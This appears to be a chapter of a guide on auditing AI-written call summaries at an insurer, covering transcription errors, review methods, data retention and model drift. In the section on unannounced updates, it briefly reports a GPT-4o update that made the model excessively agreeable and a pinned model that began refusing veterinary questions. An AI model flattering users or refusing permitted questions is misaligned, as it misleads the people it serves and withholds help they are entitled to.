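Studies seem to disagree about how transcription errors affect summaries. Sanni and colleagues had nine language models summarise simulated medical consultations, first from human transcripts and then from Whisper's, which had a word error rate of about 24%. Another language model scored the summaries on criteria such as whether they gave the right diagnosis and treatment. Sanni and colleagues report that scores were 2 to 5 points lower on average with Whisper's transcripts. Their table shows a mean fall of about 2 points out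 of 100, with seven models scoring lower and two scoring higher. An automatic measure of similarity to an expert's summary showed no real difference.

*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025), a review of two competitions in transcribing speech from distant microphones, found an even smaller effect. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash summarised each team's transcripts of office meetings, which lasted about six minutes, in about 200 words. The best transcripts had an error rate of about 11% and the worst about 70%, counting words attributed to the wrong speaker as errors. Most differences between the summaries' scores were too small to distinguish from chance. Even transcripts with more than half the words wrong or attributed to the wrong speaker led to summaries that scored roughly as well as those from the best transcripts.

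These findings are compatible because a transcript usually contains more evidence for a call's gist than for its details. Suppose a recogniser gets each word wrong 10% of the time, independently. If Hale says "roof" four times, the chance that all four are wrong is 1 in 10,000. A number that she says once has a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong. Real errors are less independent, since a bad line or an unfamiliar surname can cause the same mistake repeatedly, but the recogniser is still much more likely to lose a sum of money than the subject of the call. The language model can also use context to repair some errors. If the transcript has "tights" torn off a roof, the model can easily guess "tiles", but nothing in the context distinguishes fifteen from fifty.

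The scores also measure different things. In the meetings study, GPT-4o rated whole summaries on short scales, and a single wrong figure hardly affects such a rating. Fluency scores were almost the same for every system. Factual consistency correlated most strongly with transcription errors, at −0.54. Cornell and colleagues also took correct transcripts and assigned every remark to a random speaker, which produced an error rate of 114% because each misattributed word counts twice. They report that summary scores fell appreciably only when they deleted half the words, whether or not they also reassigned the speakers. Such scores are of little use to an insurer that needs to know who promised to ring whom. Cornell and colleagues advise against judging transcription by its summaries when an application needs reliable transcripts.

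Finally, a summary can avoid errors by becoming vague, as many did in the study by Sung and colleagues. In one Spanish conversation, errors in transcription and translation made the description of the topics more generic, though still accurate, and removed the connections between some facts. These changes reduced only coverage. Other facts were distorted, which also lowered faithfulness. For example, the description of a man named Ernesto changed from "buying a car and learning to drive" to "planning to purchase a car". A stable summary score is therefore weak evidence that the names and numbers have been preserved.

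### Noise and masks

A study led by the US Veterans Health Administration tested whole systems on difficult audio. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases.

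The gap between the clinicians' and AI scribes' scores varied widely. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* reports that in a back pain visit with background noise, the clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI scribes 20.3. In a chest pain visit where both people wore masks, the averages were 42.2 and 34.8. The clinicians worked from the same recordings, so the necessary information was audible despite the noise. A human listener could therefore have found errors that a check against a poor transcript would miss.

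The study doesn't show how much of the gap came from speech recognition, because each type of difficult audio appeared in a different medical case and the scores cover qualities such as organisation as well as accuracy. The Hospitalist adds that the researchers could not report results for individual products and that nobody edited the AI notes before the raters saw them. A clinician or call handler who corrects the draft might remove some of the errors.

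### Three ways for people to use the audio

An insurer can have a person listen to the whole call, have a second speech recogniser transcribe it, replay only the passage behind each statement in the summary, or give the audio to a model that judges the summary directly. The times below are invented for a 12-minute call and cover only human work.

| Method | Human work | Time per call |
|---|---|---|
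| Full listening | Hear the call and mark the summary | 20 minutes |
| Second recogniser | Replay 12 disputed passages of 20 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Replay by timestamp | Replay six passages of 30 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Audio-language model | Check one verdict in 20 by full listening | 1 minute on average |

Full listening should start without the transcript or the summary. The reviewer plays the call, lists the important facts, then opens the summary to mark each statement and look for omissions. The reviewer opens the transcript last, to find out where an error arose. This order matters because people tend to hear what they have just read. A reviewer who has read "fifty tiles" is more likely to hear "fifty". Harrington and colleagues cite experiments on forensic recordings in which seeing a transcript changed what listeners thought they heard.

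This method is the most complete and takes the most time. At 20 minutes each, the 10,000 calls in an ordinary week would take about 3,300 hours, or 90 people working 37 hours each, so the insurer can use it only on a sample. Transcribing the calls in full by hand would take even longer, typically four to ten times the length of each recording.

Listeners also have limits. They cannot hear what was said while a recording was paused, and they need the option of marking a passage as unintelligible instead of guessing. Tone is especially hard to judge. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) asked seven students to choose which of two replies suited a speaker's tone in a single remark. The students got between 54% and 72% right, when guessing would give 50%. In a separate test with whole conversations, four students, one of whom had also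 taken the first test, each got around 90% right. A statement such as "customer was annoyed" is therefore harder to verify than a number, and a reviewer should judge it from the whole call.

A second speech recogniser reduces the work of finding transcription errors. The insurer runs a different product on the same recording, lines up the two transcripts and lists the differences. It discards trivial ones, such as "gonna" and "going to", and sends differences in names, numbers, negations and speakers to a reviewer, who replays those passages. If the second product transcribes "fifteen", the reviewer will replay the passage about Hale's tiles.

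Ellis and colleagues explain that transcripts are hard to align because recognisers divide speech in different places, their timestamps drift, and short replies such as "yes" and "okay" are easy to match with the wrong question. They matched the transcripts with a language model and then corrected its results with fixed rules.

Comparing two recognisers' transcripts cannot reveal an error that both make. If each gets 5% of important details wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.25% of details. But if the second recogniser repeats 40% of the first one's errors, 2% of details will be wrong without any disagreement to reveal them. Poor audio and similar training data make shared errors likely. Most teams in the competitions that Cornell and colleagues reviewed combined several recognisers, but even the best had an error rate above 30% on recordings of dinner parties.

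Using a language model to settle the disagreements from the text alone can damage correct transcripts. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to correct transcripts with and without the audio. When it corrected its own drafts without the audio, it introduced errors into 13–32% of those that had been correct. In one case, it changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". With the audio, it introduced errors into only 1–3%.

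The results also support using an independent recogniser. When Gemini received another recogniser's transcript, adding the audio helped it repair more errors. In medical dictation, for example, it corrected "see you soon" to "seizure". When Gemini received its own draft, adding the audio reduced the number of repairs. The instructions differed between the versions with and without audio, so the audio may not explain the whole effect, and a second model, Voxtral, did not show the same pattern. Listening to the passage is the safest way to settle a disagreement.

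Replay by timestamp starts from the summary instead. The reviewer, or a program, splits the summary into statements and finds the transcript lines that seem to support each one. The reviewer then uses the timestamps on those lines to find the right part of the recording, and plays it with a few seconds on either side. For "about fifty tiles are missing", half a minute of audio is enough to find the mistake. The method can also expose invented text in the transcript, because the timestamp may lead to silence or hold music.

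This method cannot find omissions, because a missing fact has no statement to trace. On Friday, Hale refused to let the insurer share her phone number, and no replay would reveal that the summary left this out. A short passage can also mislead. A reviewer who replayed only Hale's request to cancel her claim would not hear her withdraw it three minutes later. Timestamps can also be wrong, and Harrington and colleagues found several faulty ones in CrisperWhisper's output. The insurer can reduce these risks by also replaying a few randomly chosen passages from each call and any long stretch of speech for which the transcript has few words. But only listening to the whole call gives a reviewer a fair chance of finding every omission.

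### Audio-language models as judges

An audio-language model accepts sound as well as text, so it could in principle replace the listener. The insurer would send it the recording and the summary and ask whether the call supports each statement and what the summary leaves out. This requires no transcript and little human time. However, it needs more computing than checking text, because a recording takes up far more of a model's input than its transcript does. Cornell and colleagues note that this raises the cost and that models still have difficulty with long recordings.

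The main doubt is whether the model's verdict depends on the audio at all. *DEAF* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on clips in which the words and the sound conflict, such as a cheerful sentence in a sad voice. No model identified the speaker's tone correctly more than 14.6% of the time. This is worse than the 25% expected from guessing among the four emotions, because the models' answers usually matched the words. When the prompt also described the wrong emotion, the best result was 3.4%. Some models did much better on the speaker's sex and age, with more than 70% correct when only the words were misleading.

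Judges can also copy text that is supposed to help them. In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested six models on recordings of actors. With the audio alone, the models identified the right emotion in between 13% and 68% of clips. When the recordings came with a written description that named the wrong emotion, five of the six were right in no more than 10% of clips. A wrong label for the language of a recording did much less damage, and four of the six still identified at least 97% of the languages correctly. Park and colleagues conclude that a judge can resist a false label when it can readily recognise the right answer for itself.

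Miller and colleagues tested models on pairs of recordings that had the same words but differed in tone or in when the speaker became frustrated. Some models matched both recordings to the right replies when given the whole pair. They did much worse when given one recording and asked to choose between the replies, which is closer to how a company would use a judge. A model can therefore have the necessary ability but fail to use it in ordinary work.

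These three audits mostly concern tone, voice and background sound, so they do not show that a judge would miss the difference between "fifteen" and "fifty". The evidence on words is more encouraging, but it also suggests that text can anchor a model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribed medical dictation a second time, its word error rate improved by 2.5 percentage points if it had only the audio, but by only 0.8 points if it also had its first draft. Kudryavtsev and colleagues suggest that the draft may have led it to keep its earlier errors, though the instructions also differed. A summary that says "fifty tiles" could have the same effect on a judge.

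An insurer can test whether the judge uses the audio. It takes 100 stored calls with statements that people have confirmed, and changes one number or negation in half the summaries. The judge assesses each summary with the right recording, and then with that of a different call. A judge that uses the audio should accept the correct statements only with the right recording. If the verdicts are the same both times, they come from the text. The insurer should run this test on the exact model and prompt it plans to use, because newer models may do better than those in the audits. It can also have the model transcribe the relevant passage before seeing the summary, so that the summary cannot influence the transcript.

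### What to keep, and for how long

All four methods need the recording. To find the cause of an error, the insurer also has to keep each stage's input and output.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Recording, with the times of any pauses | What people said, and where audio is missing |
| Recogniser's original transcript | Whether speech recognition caused the error |
| Transcript as the language model received it | Whether redaction or correction changed the words |
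| Prompt | Whether the instructions led to an omission |
| Versions of the recogniser and language model | Which other summaries may have the same fault |
| Summary before editing | What the language model wrote |
| Summary after editing | What the handler changed |

With these records, an investigator can explain all three problems in Hale's summary. The recording has "fifteen" and the original transcript has "fifty", so the recogniser caused that error. The transcript has "might get out to you on Friday" and the unedited summary has "will visit", so the language model caused that one. The £300 appears only in the edited summary, so the handler added it, and the investigator can see from the log of pauses why nobody can confirm it. If the insurer had kept only the final summary and the transcript, the number of tiles would look correct and the £300 would look like an invention by the language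 model.

Data-protection law limits how long an organisation can keep this material. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies in the European Union and, in a separate version, in Britain. Article 5 allows an organisation to keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires, without setting a fixed number of days. It also limits the data held to what that purpose needs, and requires the data to be accurate, which is a reason to keep a recording long enough to check the summary. Article 13 requires the organisation to tell people how long it will keep their data, or how it decides. Hale's remark about her mother's breathing machine needs extra care because Article 9 gives health data special protection.

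Other rules set minimum periods. In the European Union, Article 16 of the investment services directive MiFID II requires investment firms to keep recordings of calls about client orders for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks. That duty does not cover a call about roof tiles, so an insurer has to set its own period for each type of call, based on the applicable law and the time it needs for checks and complaints.

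Retention periods for different records also have to be coordinated. ACC, New Zealand's accident insurer, keeps the recording for 90 days but discards its tool's transcript as soon as the call ends. On day 30, a reviewer could still compare the final note with the recording, but could not see the exact text the language model received. Logs like NatWest's would help with that part of the investigation, but the reviewer would still need the audio to find a transcription error.

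Hale's insurer could keep all the records in the table for 90 days and draw its audit sample early enough to finish checking before the recordings expire. After that, it could keep the reviewers' verdicts, the types of error and the software versions without the callers' names or words. If there were a complaint or dispute about a call, the insurer would suspend deletion of that call's records. A reference set is harder to maintain, because the insurer will want to rerun its stored calls for years. To keep real recordings that long, the insurer would need a clear purpose, a lawful basis, restricted access and a review date.

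Simulated calls avoid much of this difficulty. The Veterans Health Administration study used actors as patients, and Sanni and colleagues chose simulated consultations partly because releasing real ones could breach confidentiality. With the actors' permission, an insurer could keep such recordings as long as it needed. But Sanni and colleagues warn that simulated conversations may lack the interruptions, distractions and background noise of real ones. The insurer could add traffic noise, bad lines and overlapping speech to its simulated storm calls, and compare the results with those from a fresh sample of real calls before the real recordings expire.

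## What drift is and where it comes from

Drift is a lasting or recurring change after launch, in the calls, the system or its users, that can alter the defect rate. The defect rate is the share of summaries with at least one serious error. A single call on a terrible line is not drift, and neither is random variation in how many defects reviewers find. If an insurer has a steady defect rate of 3.5% and its reviewers check 200 randomly chosen summaries a week, they will usually find between 2 and 12 defective ones. A new speech recogniser is drift even if the summaries are just as good, because the insurer's old measurements were taken on a system it no longer uses.

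Drift can be sudden or slow. The insurer might switch speech recognisers overnight, while terms such as "heat pump" and "home battery" enter its calls gradually over several years. In *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review of how medical AI systems deteriorate, Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) warn that a gradual decline may go unnoticed without continuous monitoring. Drift can also be seasonal, as with winter storms.

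### Sources of drift at an insurer

| What changes | Example | How it could cause errors |
|---|---|---|
| Call mix | Storm claims rise from 5% to 40% of calls | More calls are of the type with the worst summaries |
| Products, policy wording or vocabulary | A new policy has a separate excess (the part of a loss that the customer pays) for roofs | The summary gives the wrong excess |
| Season | Callers ring from outdoors about several problems at once, and temporary staff answer | Noise hides words, and details of one problem end up under another |
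| Recogniser, prompt or language model | The supplier replaces the model | The new model leaves out different things |
| Staff behaviour | Handlers stop reading numbers back to callers | A misheard number has no second mention to correct it |

The insurer's staff know when new policy wording takes effect, but a supplier may update a model without telling anyone. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, recommends distinguishing vendors' updates from local changes because the two may need different monitoring.

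A surge in calls after a storm combines several kinds of drift. Callers describe damage to a roof, a fence and a car in one conversation while relatives join in, and some handlers are temporary staff who barely know the policies. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a Canadian test of six products, found that side conversations, multiple speakers and complex conditions affected the accuracy of both transcripts and notes. The recogniser may also invent more text when the audio differs from what it usually handles, as Atwany and colleagues found.

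Length alone is a less reliable warning sign. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025), a small language model summarised Wikipedia texts of eight different lengths, the longest eight times the shortest. Faithfulness ranged from 79% to 87%, with no steady fall as length increased, and was highest for the longest texts. A long call may still lead to a longer summary, with more statements that could be wrong. *One note in three* (2026), a count of errors in notes by three AI scribes, raises this possibility, but in the only comparison it could make, one product averaged slightly fewer errors per note with a detailed template (0.447) than with a short one (0.461). The insurer should therefore measure the defect rate for long calls instead of assuming it is high.

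Staff can raise or lower the defect rate. Handlers who notice that the summariser picks up a spoken recap may start ending each call with one, which improves the drafts. Others may stop reading the drafts after months of finding nothing wrong, so more errors reach the file even though the drafts are no worse.

Summaries can also influence later calls. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that a deployed language model's outputs belong to a continuing process because they affect later prompts and decisions. Suppose Hale rings again, and a new handler reads her file and says, "I see about fifty tiles came off." Hale, who is worried about her mother, says, "Yes, it's a mess." The recording of the second call now appears to support the wrong number that the recogniser produced in the first.

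### Covariate shift and concept drift

The standard terms for drift come from machine learning, where a program usually predicts a label Y, such as a diagnosis, from an input X, such as a set of test results. Guan and colleagues define two kinds of shift by comparing probabilities in an old and a new period:

- Covariate shift: P_old(X) ≠ P_new(X), but P_old(Y | X) = P_new(Y | X). The inputs change, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. An example is a model developed on elderly patients and then used on younger ones.
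- Concept shift, also called concept drift: P_old(Y | X) ≠ P_new(Y | X). The right answer for the same input changes, for example because doctors adopt new diagnostic guidelines.

For a call summariser, X is the recorded call and Y is the content that a correct summary must include. A storm week causes covariate shift because calls like Hale's become more common, but each still needs the same summary as before.

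New policy wording can cause concept drift. Suppose that from November the insurer pays for storm damage only if someone has inspected the roof in the past five years. If Hale mentions in passing that a roofer looked at her roof in the spring, the summary can omit this in October but must include it in November, even if the call is identical. If the insurer does not update its prompt, the summariser will keep writing summaries as if the October policy still applied. In practice, the inputs will probably change too, as customers start to ask about inspections.

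Replacing the language model fits neither definition, because the calls and what their summaries should contain stay the same. Xie notes that drift in deployed language models is broader than traditional concept drift, because it can also arise in the model, the tools and documents it uses, user feedback, or the rules about what it refuses.

Guan and colleagues also define label shift, in which classes become more or less common but the typical inputs for each class stay the same, as when a disease spreads during an outbreak. Label shift matters for an automatic checker because the checker sorts summaries into two classes, defective and sound. The checker can also drift when its supplier updates it.

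The most useful question for the insurer is whether the same kind of call has become more or less likely to get a defective summary. Concept drift and a new model can both change that likelihood, while covariate shift changes which calls arrive. The overall defect rate can change for either reason.

### The arithmetic of a storm week

The overall defect rate is an average of the rates for each type of call, weighted by that type's share of all calls:

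overall defect rate = Σ (share of calls of type k × defect rate for type k)

The table applies this formula to invented figures for the insurer. In the last column, new policy wording has also raised the defect rate for storm claims from 12% to 18%.

| Type of call | Ordinary week | Storm week | Storm week with new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70% × 2% = 1.4% | 40% × 2% = 0.8% | 40% × 2% = 0.8% |
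| Ordinary claim | 25% × 6% = 1.5% | 20% × 6% = 1.2% | 20% × 6% = 1.2% |
| Storm claim | 5% × 12% = 0.6% | 40% × 12% = 4.8% | 40% × 18% = 7.2% |
| Overall defect rate | 3.5% | 6.8% | 9.2% |
| Calls | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Defective summaries | 350 | 1,360 | 1,840 |

In the storm week, the overall defect rate almost doubles from 3.5% to 6.8%, though summaries of each type of call are as good as before. A manager who saw only the total might blame the language model and waste the week testing it. The rise is still a problem for customers. Storm claims alone produce 960 defective summaries, compared with 60 in an ordinary week, and the insurer needs more people to check them.

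With the new wording, the overall rate reaches 9.2%, which is 5.7 percentage points higher than in the ordinary week. The changed mix of calls accounts for 3.3 points of that rise, and worse summaries of storm claims account for the other 2.4.

This split depends on the order of the calculation, which here changes the mix first and the defect rate second. If the insurer instead applied the new wording's defect rate to an ordinary week's mix first, the overall rate would rise by only 0.3 points, because storm claims are 5% of calls and their rate rises by 6 points. The change in mix would then account for the other 5.4. The two methods differ by 2.1 points because the new wording raises the overall rate more when storm claims are a larger share of calls. The insurer should choose one order and use it every time. Starting with the mix suits a storm, because the 2.4 points then measure the effect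 of the new wording on the calls that actually came in.

The number of defective summaries also depends on call volume. If the insurer had taken 20,000 calls with the ordinary mix and rates, it would have had 700 defective summaries instead of 350. The storm mix adds 660 and the new wording adds another 480, for a total of 1,840.

A change in the mix of calls can also hide a decline in summary quality. Suppose that in a calm summer week 80% of calls are routine, 19% are about ordinary claims and 1% are about storms. At the usual defect rates for each type, the overall rate would be about 2.9%. If an update raised the rate for routine calls from 2% to 2.8%, the overall rate would be about 3.5%, the same as in an ordinary week, even though routine summaries had 40% more defects.

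The result also depends on how finely the insurer divides its calls. Suppose three-quarters of storm callers usually have a clear line, and 10% of their summaries have defects. The rest have a bad line, and 18% of theirs do. The average defect rate is 12%. If the storm damages the phone network and every caller has a bad line, the rate for storm claims will rise to 18%, even if the policy wording and the model stay the same. Summaries of storm claims would get worse because the mix of calls within that type had changed. Recording the quality of the line, the length of the call and the number of problems discussed would help to separate such causes.

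### What NatWest's monitoring found

NatWest's AUTOSUMM paper includes a rare published example of monitoring calls for drift. Gupta and colleagues built a baseline from 600,000 sentences spoken over two months of conversations. They converted each sentence into a list of 384 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings had similar lists. They then compressed the lists, grouped them into 77 clusters, and used a language model to identify each cluster's topic. The share of sentences in each cluster gave the bank a profile of normal conversations.

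The bank compares new conversations with this kind of baseline every day, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two sets of running totals:

D = max |F_reference(x) − F_live(x)|

F(x) is the share of the data at or below x. A result of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and 1 means they do not overlap. For Hale's insurer, the running totals for routine calls, ordinary claims and storm claims are 70%, 95% and 100% in an ordinary week, and 40%, 60% and 100% in a storm week. The gaps are 30, 35 and 0 percentage points, so D is 0.35. With categories, the result can depend on their order; for example, putting storm claims second would give 0.30. Topic clusters have no natural order, so a company that uses this statistic on them has to choose one order and keep to it.

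NatWest's values over one holiday season were much smaller than 0.35.

| Period | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic |
|---|---|
| First half of December | 0.027 |
| Second half of December | 0.046 |
| First half of January | 0.025 |
| Second half of January | 0.017 |

The clusters that changed most in late December match what people would be expected to talk about at that time of year.

| Topic cluster | Change |
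|---|---|
| Personal and non-financial conversation, such as holiday plans and urgent tasks | +15.1% |
| Loans, debts and property finance | −6.5% |
| Pensions and retirement planning | −6.2% |
| Interest rates and financial markets | −5.9% |
| Banking processes and transactions | −4.8% |

The paper doesn't specify whether these changes are relative or in percentage points. If the statistic compares the clusters' shares, the changes must be relative, because a rise of 15.1 percentage points in one cluster would make D at least 0.075. A relative rise of 15.1% would take a cluster from 4% of the sentences to about 4.6%, a fairly small change.

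Gupta and colleagues describe the late December increase as significant. They set their threshold by bootstrapping, using 5,000 rounds of random sampling from the existing data to see how much the statistic varies by chance. They do not give the resulting threshold. Significance shows that the topics changed, but with this much data, even a change too small to matter can be significant. Two months of conversations produced 600,000 sentences, so half a month would produce about 150,000. For that many sentences, the textbook formula would count any D above about 0.004 as significant, and even the lowest value in the table is four times that. The true threshold is probably higher, because the formula assumes that sentences are independent, and sentences from the same call are not.

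The paper shows that the inputs changed in late December, but it gives no accuracy figures for that period, so whether summaries got worse is unknown. In its analysis of advisers' edits, 89% of more than 300 summaries needed no edits, but the paper does not date the two weeks they came from. More talk about holidays could have made summaries worse by burying the financial details, or better by leaving fewer details to get wrong.

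Hale's insurer would face the same limit. In the storm week, D is 0.35 whether the defect rate for storm claims is 12% or 18%. If a supplier replaced the language model in an ordinary week, D would be 0 however bad the new summaries were. The insurer can use call monitoring to help decide when to check more summaries, but not as a substitute for checking them.

NatWest also tracks the summaries themselves, including their length, layout, themes and mix of names, dates and sums of money. A new model could change these even if the calls stayed the same. Gupta and colleagues report no trends in these measures and acknowledge a need for automatic alerts, tracking at each stage and comparisons between model versions.

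NatWest's exclusion of very short calls is more clearly linked to quality, because summaries of those calls had contained more hallucinations. A rise in short calls could therefore raise the defect rate of a system that doesn't filter them out. Storms can cause such a rise, because customers ring to ask whether anyone has read their last message.

Introducing the filter also changes the measured defect rate. Suppose that 1,000 of the insurer's 7,000 routine calls last less than three minutes, and 50 of their summaries are defective. Excluding those calls leaves 300 defective summaries out of 9,000, so the overall rate falls from 3.5% to 3.3% even though no summary has improved. Staff would have to write the notes for the 1,000 short calls, and nobody would have measured the defect rate of those notes. The insurer should mark the date of such a change on its charts and recalculate the earlier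 rates without short calls.

### Retired models and staged replacement

A company that rents a language model has to replace it when the provider retires it. The deprecation dates of NatWest's three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo fell within about five months, so a bank that moved to the next version each time would have had to test three replacements in that period.

Replacing the model can also change other parts of the system. The paper lists a limit of 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for the GPT-3.5 versions and 128,000 for the newer GPT-4o mini. NatWest's longest calls typically have transcripts of 12,000 words, or about 16,000 tokens by the usual rule of thumb, which leaves no room for the prompt or the summary. The system therefore has to split such a transcript for the older model but can give the newer one the whole text. This would remove errors from merging the pieces, but the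 model might overlook more details in a long text. The average score could stay the same while the kinds of error changed.

NatWest replaces models in four phases:

1. Offline testing: the new model summarises stored conversations.
2. Shadow mode: the old and new models both summarise live calls, but staff see only the old model's summaries.
3. Limited rollout: the new model handles a growing share of the work.
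4. Full deployment: the new model takes over once it meets the bank's benchmarks.

The bank also keeps earlier versions of its prompts and has a procedure for returning to a stable version if the new model behaves unexpectedly.

Shadow mode is especially useful because both models summarise the same calls, so a difference between them cannot come from a change in the mix of calls. But the test covers only the calls that arrive while it runs. If Hale's insurer tested a new model on 1,000 calls in an ordinary week, about 50 would be storm claims. The old model would produce about 6 defective summaries of those claims, and a new model with a defect rate of 18% would produce about 9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The insurer should add stored or simulated storm calls to the test instead of waiting for the next storm.

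A limited rollout protects customers but makes a problem harder to see in the combined results. If the new model has an overall defect rate of 5% and handles a tenth of the calls, the insurer's rate rises only from 3.5% to 3.65%. The insurer therefore needs to report results separately for each model.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes making such tests compulsory, with automatic checks that block a model update until it meets set standards for performance and safety. This works well when the customer chooses when to update, but it cannot block a change that the supplier makes to the model while keeping the same name.

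### Unannounced updates

Suppliers usually offer a model under a general name, which they can redirect to newer versions, and under dated names, which are supposed to stay fixed. Using a dated name is often called pinning the version.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study of changing models, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. GPT-4 got better at questions that required several pieces of information, and GPT-3.5 got worse. The models are long out of date, but the results show that a newer version can be better at one task and worse at another.

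The fall in GPT-4's score on prime numbers shows a change in behaviour, but not necessarily a loss of ability. Half of the 1,000 test numbers were prime, and the June version scored about 50% by answering "composite" almost every time. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4 because it no longer worked through the steps as the prompt asked. GPT-4 also became worse at following simple formatting instructions, which would matter for a summariser that depends on its prompt for headings and a word limit. However, Chen and colleagues did not test summaries, and they compared two named versions, so the study is not evidence of silent changes to a pinned model.

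Some differences between two runs are also just noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Chen et al., 2026) found that the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. An insurer that reruns stored calls after an update therefore needs to know how much the summaries vary without an update.

More recent work looks for changes in models whose names stay the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (each a model offered by a particular provider) for more than four months (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave to possible first tokens of a reply. These probabilities fluctuate, so the team compared each day's average with the previous day's and counted only unusually large jumps.

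The team found 37 suspected changes at 7 of the 10 providers, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. All but three were in models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up the model), where users might expect more stability. The 19 endpoints at OpenAI showed none, but Microsoft's Azure, which also offers OpenAI's models, had two across four endpoints, including one in GPT-4o. The same model can therefore change at one provider and not at another. When the team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, or show whether the answers got better or worse.

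Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 responses from six OpenAI model names, four of them dated, between March and May 2026, always using the same prompt and settings. Each response carried a code that is supposed to identify the configuration behind it. The most stable name, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 37 different codes, and the least stable returned 223. No single code accounted for more than 19% of any name's responses.

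This is compatible with the absence of changes at OpenAI in the earlier study, because the two measure different things. A provider can rotate requests among many machines and software settings without changing what the model tends to write, and Chauvin and colleagues' method would treat a steady rotation as noise. OpenAI has not fully documented what the codes mean and now marks them as deprecated. They show that configurations often change under a fixed model name, but they don't measure whether answers get worse.

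A model's behaviour can also change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same general name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), one measure of a pinned model's bias halved between June and August 2026 while a related one did not change, and the model began to refuse two questions about veterinary matters. An average over many questions could have hidden these changes.

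A provider can also release a bad update and reverse it within days. In April 2025, as Ristea and Mavroudis recount, an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days without changing the model's name. At Hale's insurer, a four-day fault in an ordinary week would affect about 5,700 summaries. If the insurer reran its reference set, a fixed collection of stored calls with human judgements, only once a month, it would probably miss the fault.

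*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) notes that updates to AI scribes are often unannounced, but such updates are not necessarily harmful. Many of the rheumatologists affected by one known update at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), thought it had improved their notes. Pinning a version still removes one source of change, since the supplier cannot simply redirect the model name to a newer model. The insurer should also record the date of every summary and rerun its reference set on a regular schedule, not only when the supplier announces an update.

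### Published series of accuracy over time

Nobody appears to have published a long series of error rates for call summaries checked against the recordings. The closest examples come from medicine, but none shows how accuracy changes in ordinary use.

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports on ChatEHR, a system that Stanford clinicians use to summarise patients' records. An automatic method found an average of 2.49 unsupported statements per summary in July 2025 and 2.33 between September and December. The share of summaries with no more than one rose from 44% to 50%. This is a small improvement at most, and it may not reflect a change in the system. The July figures come from a pilot with about 150 users, and the later ones from a general launch that attracted more than 1,000, who may have asked for easier summaries. ChatEHR also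 summarises written records, so the figures include no errors from speech recognition.

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, compared seven versions of Hyperscribe, an AI scribe, on the same 823 cases, using marking criteria written by clinicians. The first four versions, which included changes to the prompts and data format, had median scores of 83–84%. The fifth used newer language models and scored 95%, and the last two stayed at about that level. Scores still varied widely between notes, with a standard deviation of 28 points or more, so some notes remained poor. Because every version was tested on the same cases, changes in the mix of cases cannot explain the differences in score. But the study provides little evidence about drift in live use, and several of its authors work for the company that makes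 the product.

The same study followed user feedback over three months. Reports of errors fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December, while positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. There were only 107 comments, and users chose when to send them. The proportions could have changed because the notes improved, because users stopped reporting familiar faults, or because different people wrote in.

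A smaller study, *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, had two doctors in training grade a scribe's palliative medicine notes over time. Neither doctor's accuracy grades changed significantly. One doctor's grades for organisation and usefulness rose during the study, but since the rise came from a single grader, it is hard to tell whether the notes improved or the grader got used to them.

Hospitals that monitor scribes over time often track things that are easier to count. Slides by Jinoos Yazdany of UCSF, published in 2026 in the same workshop file as Lee's *AI in Clinical Practice*, report that the average progress note grew by about 5%, from 5,683 to 5,961 characters. They also describe work on how doctors' editing changes over time. Longer notes could contain more useful detail or more mistakes, and doctors might edit less because the drafts are better or because they are checking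 them less carefully.

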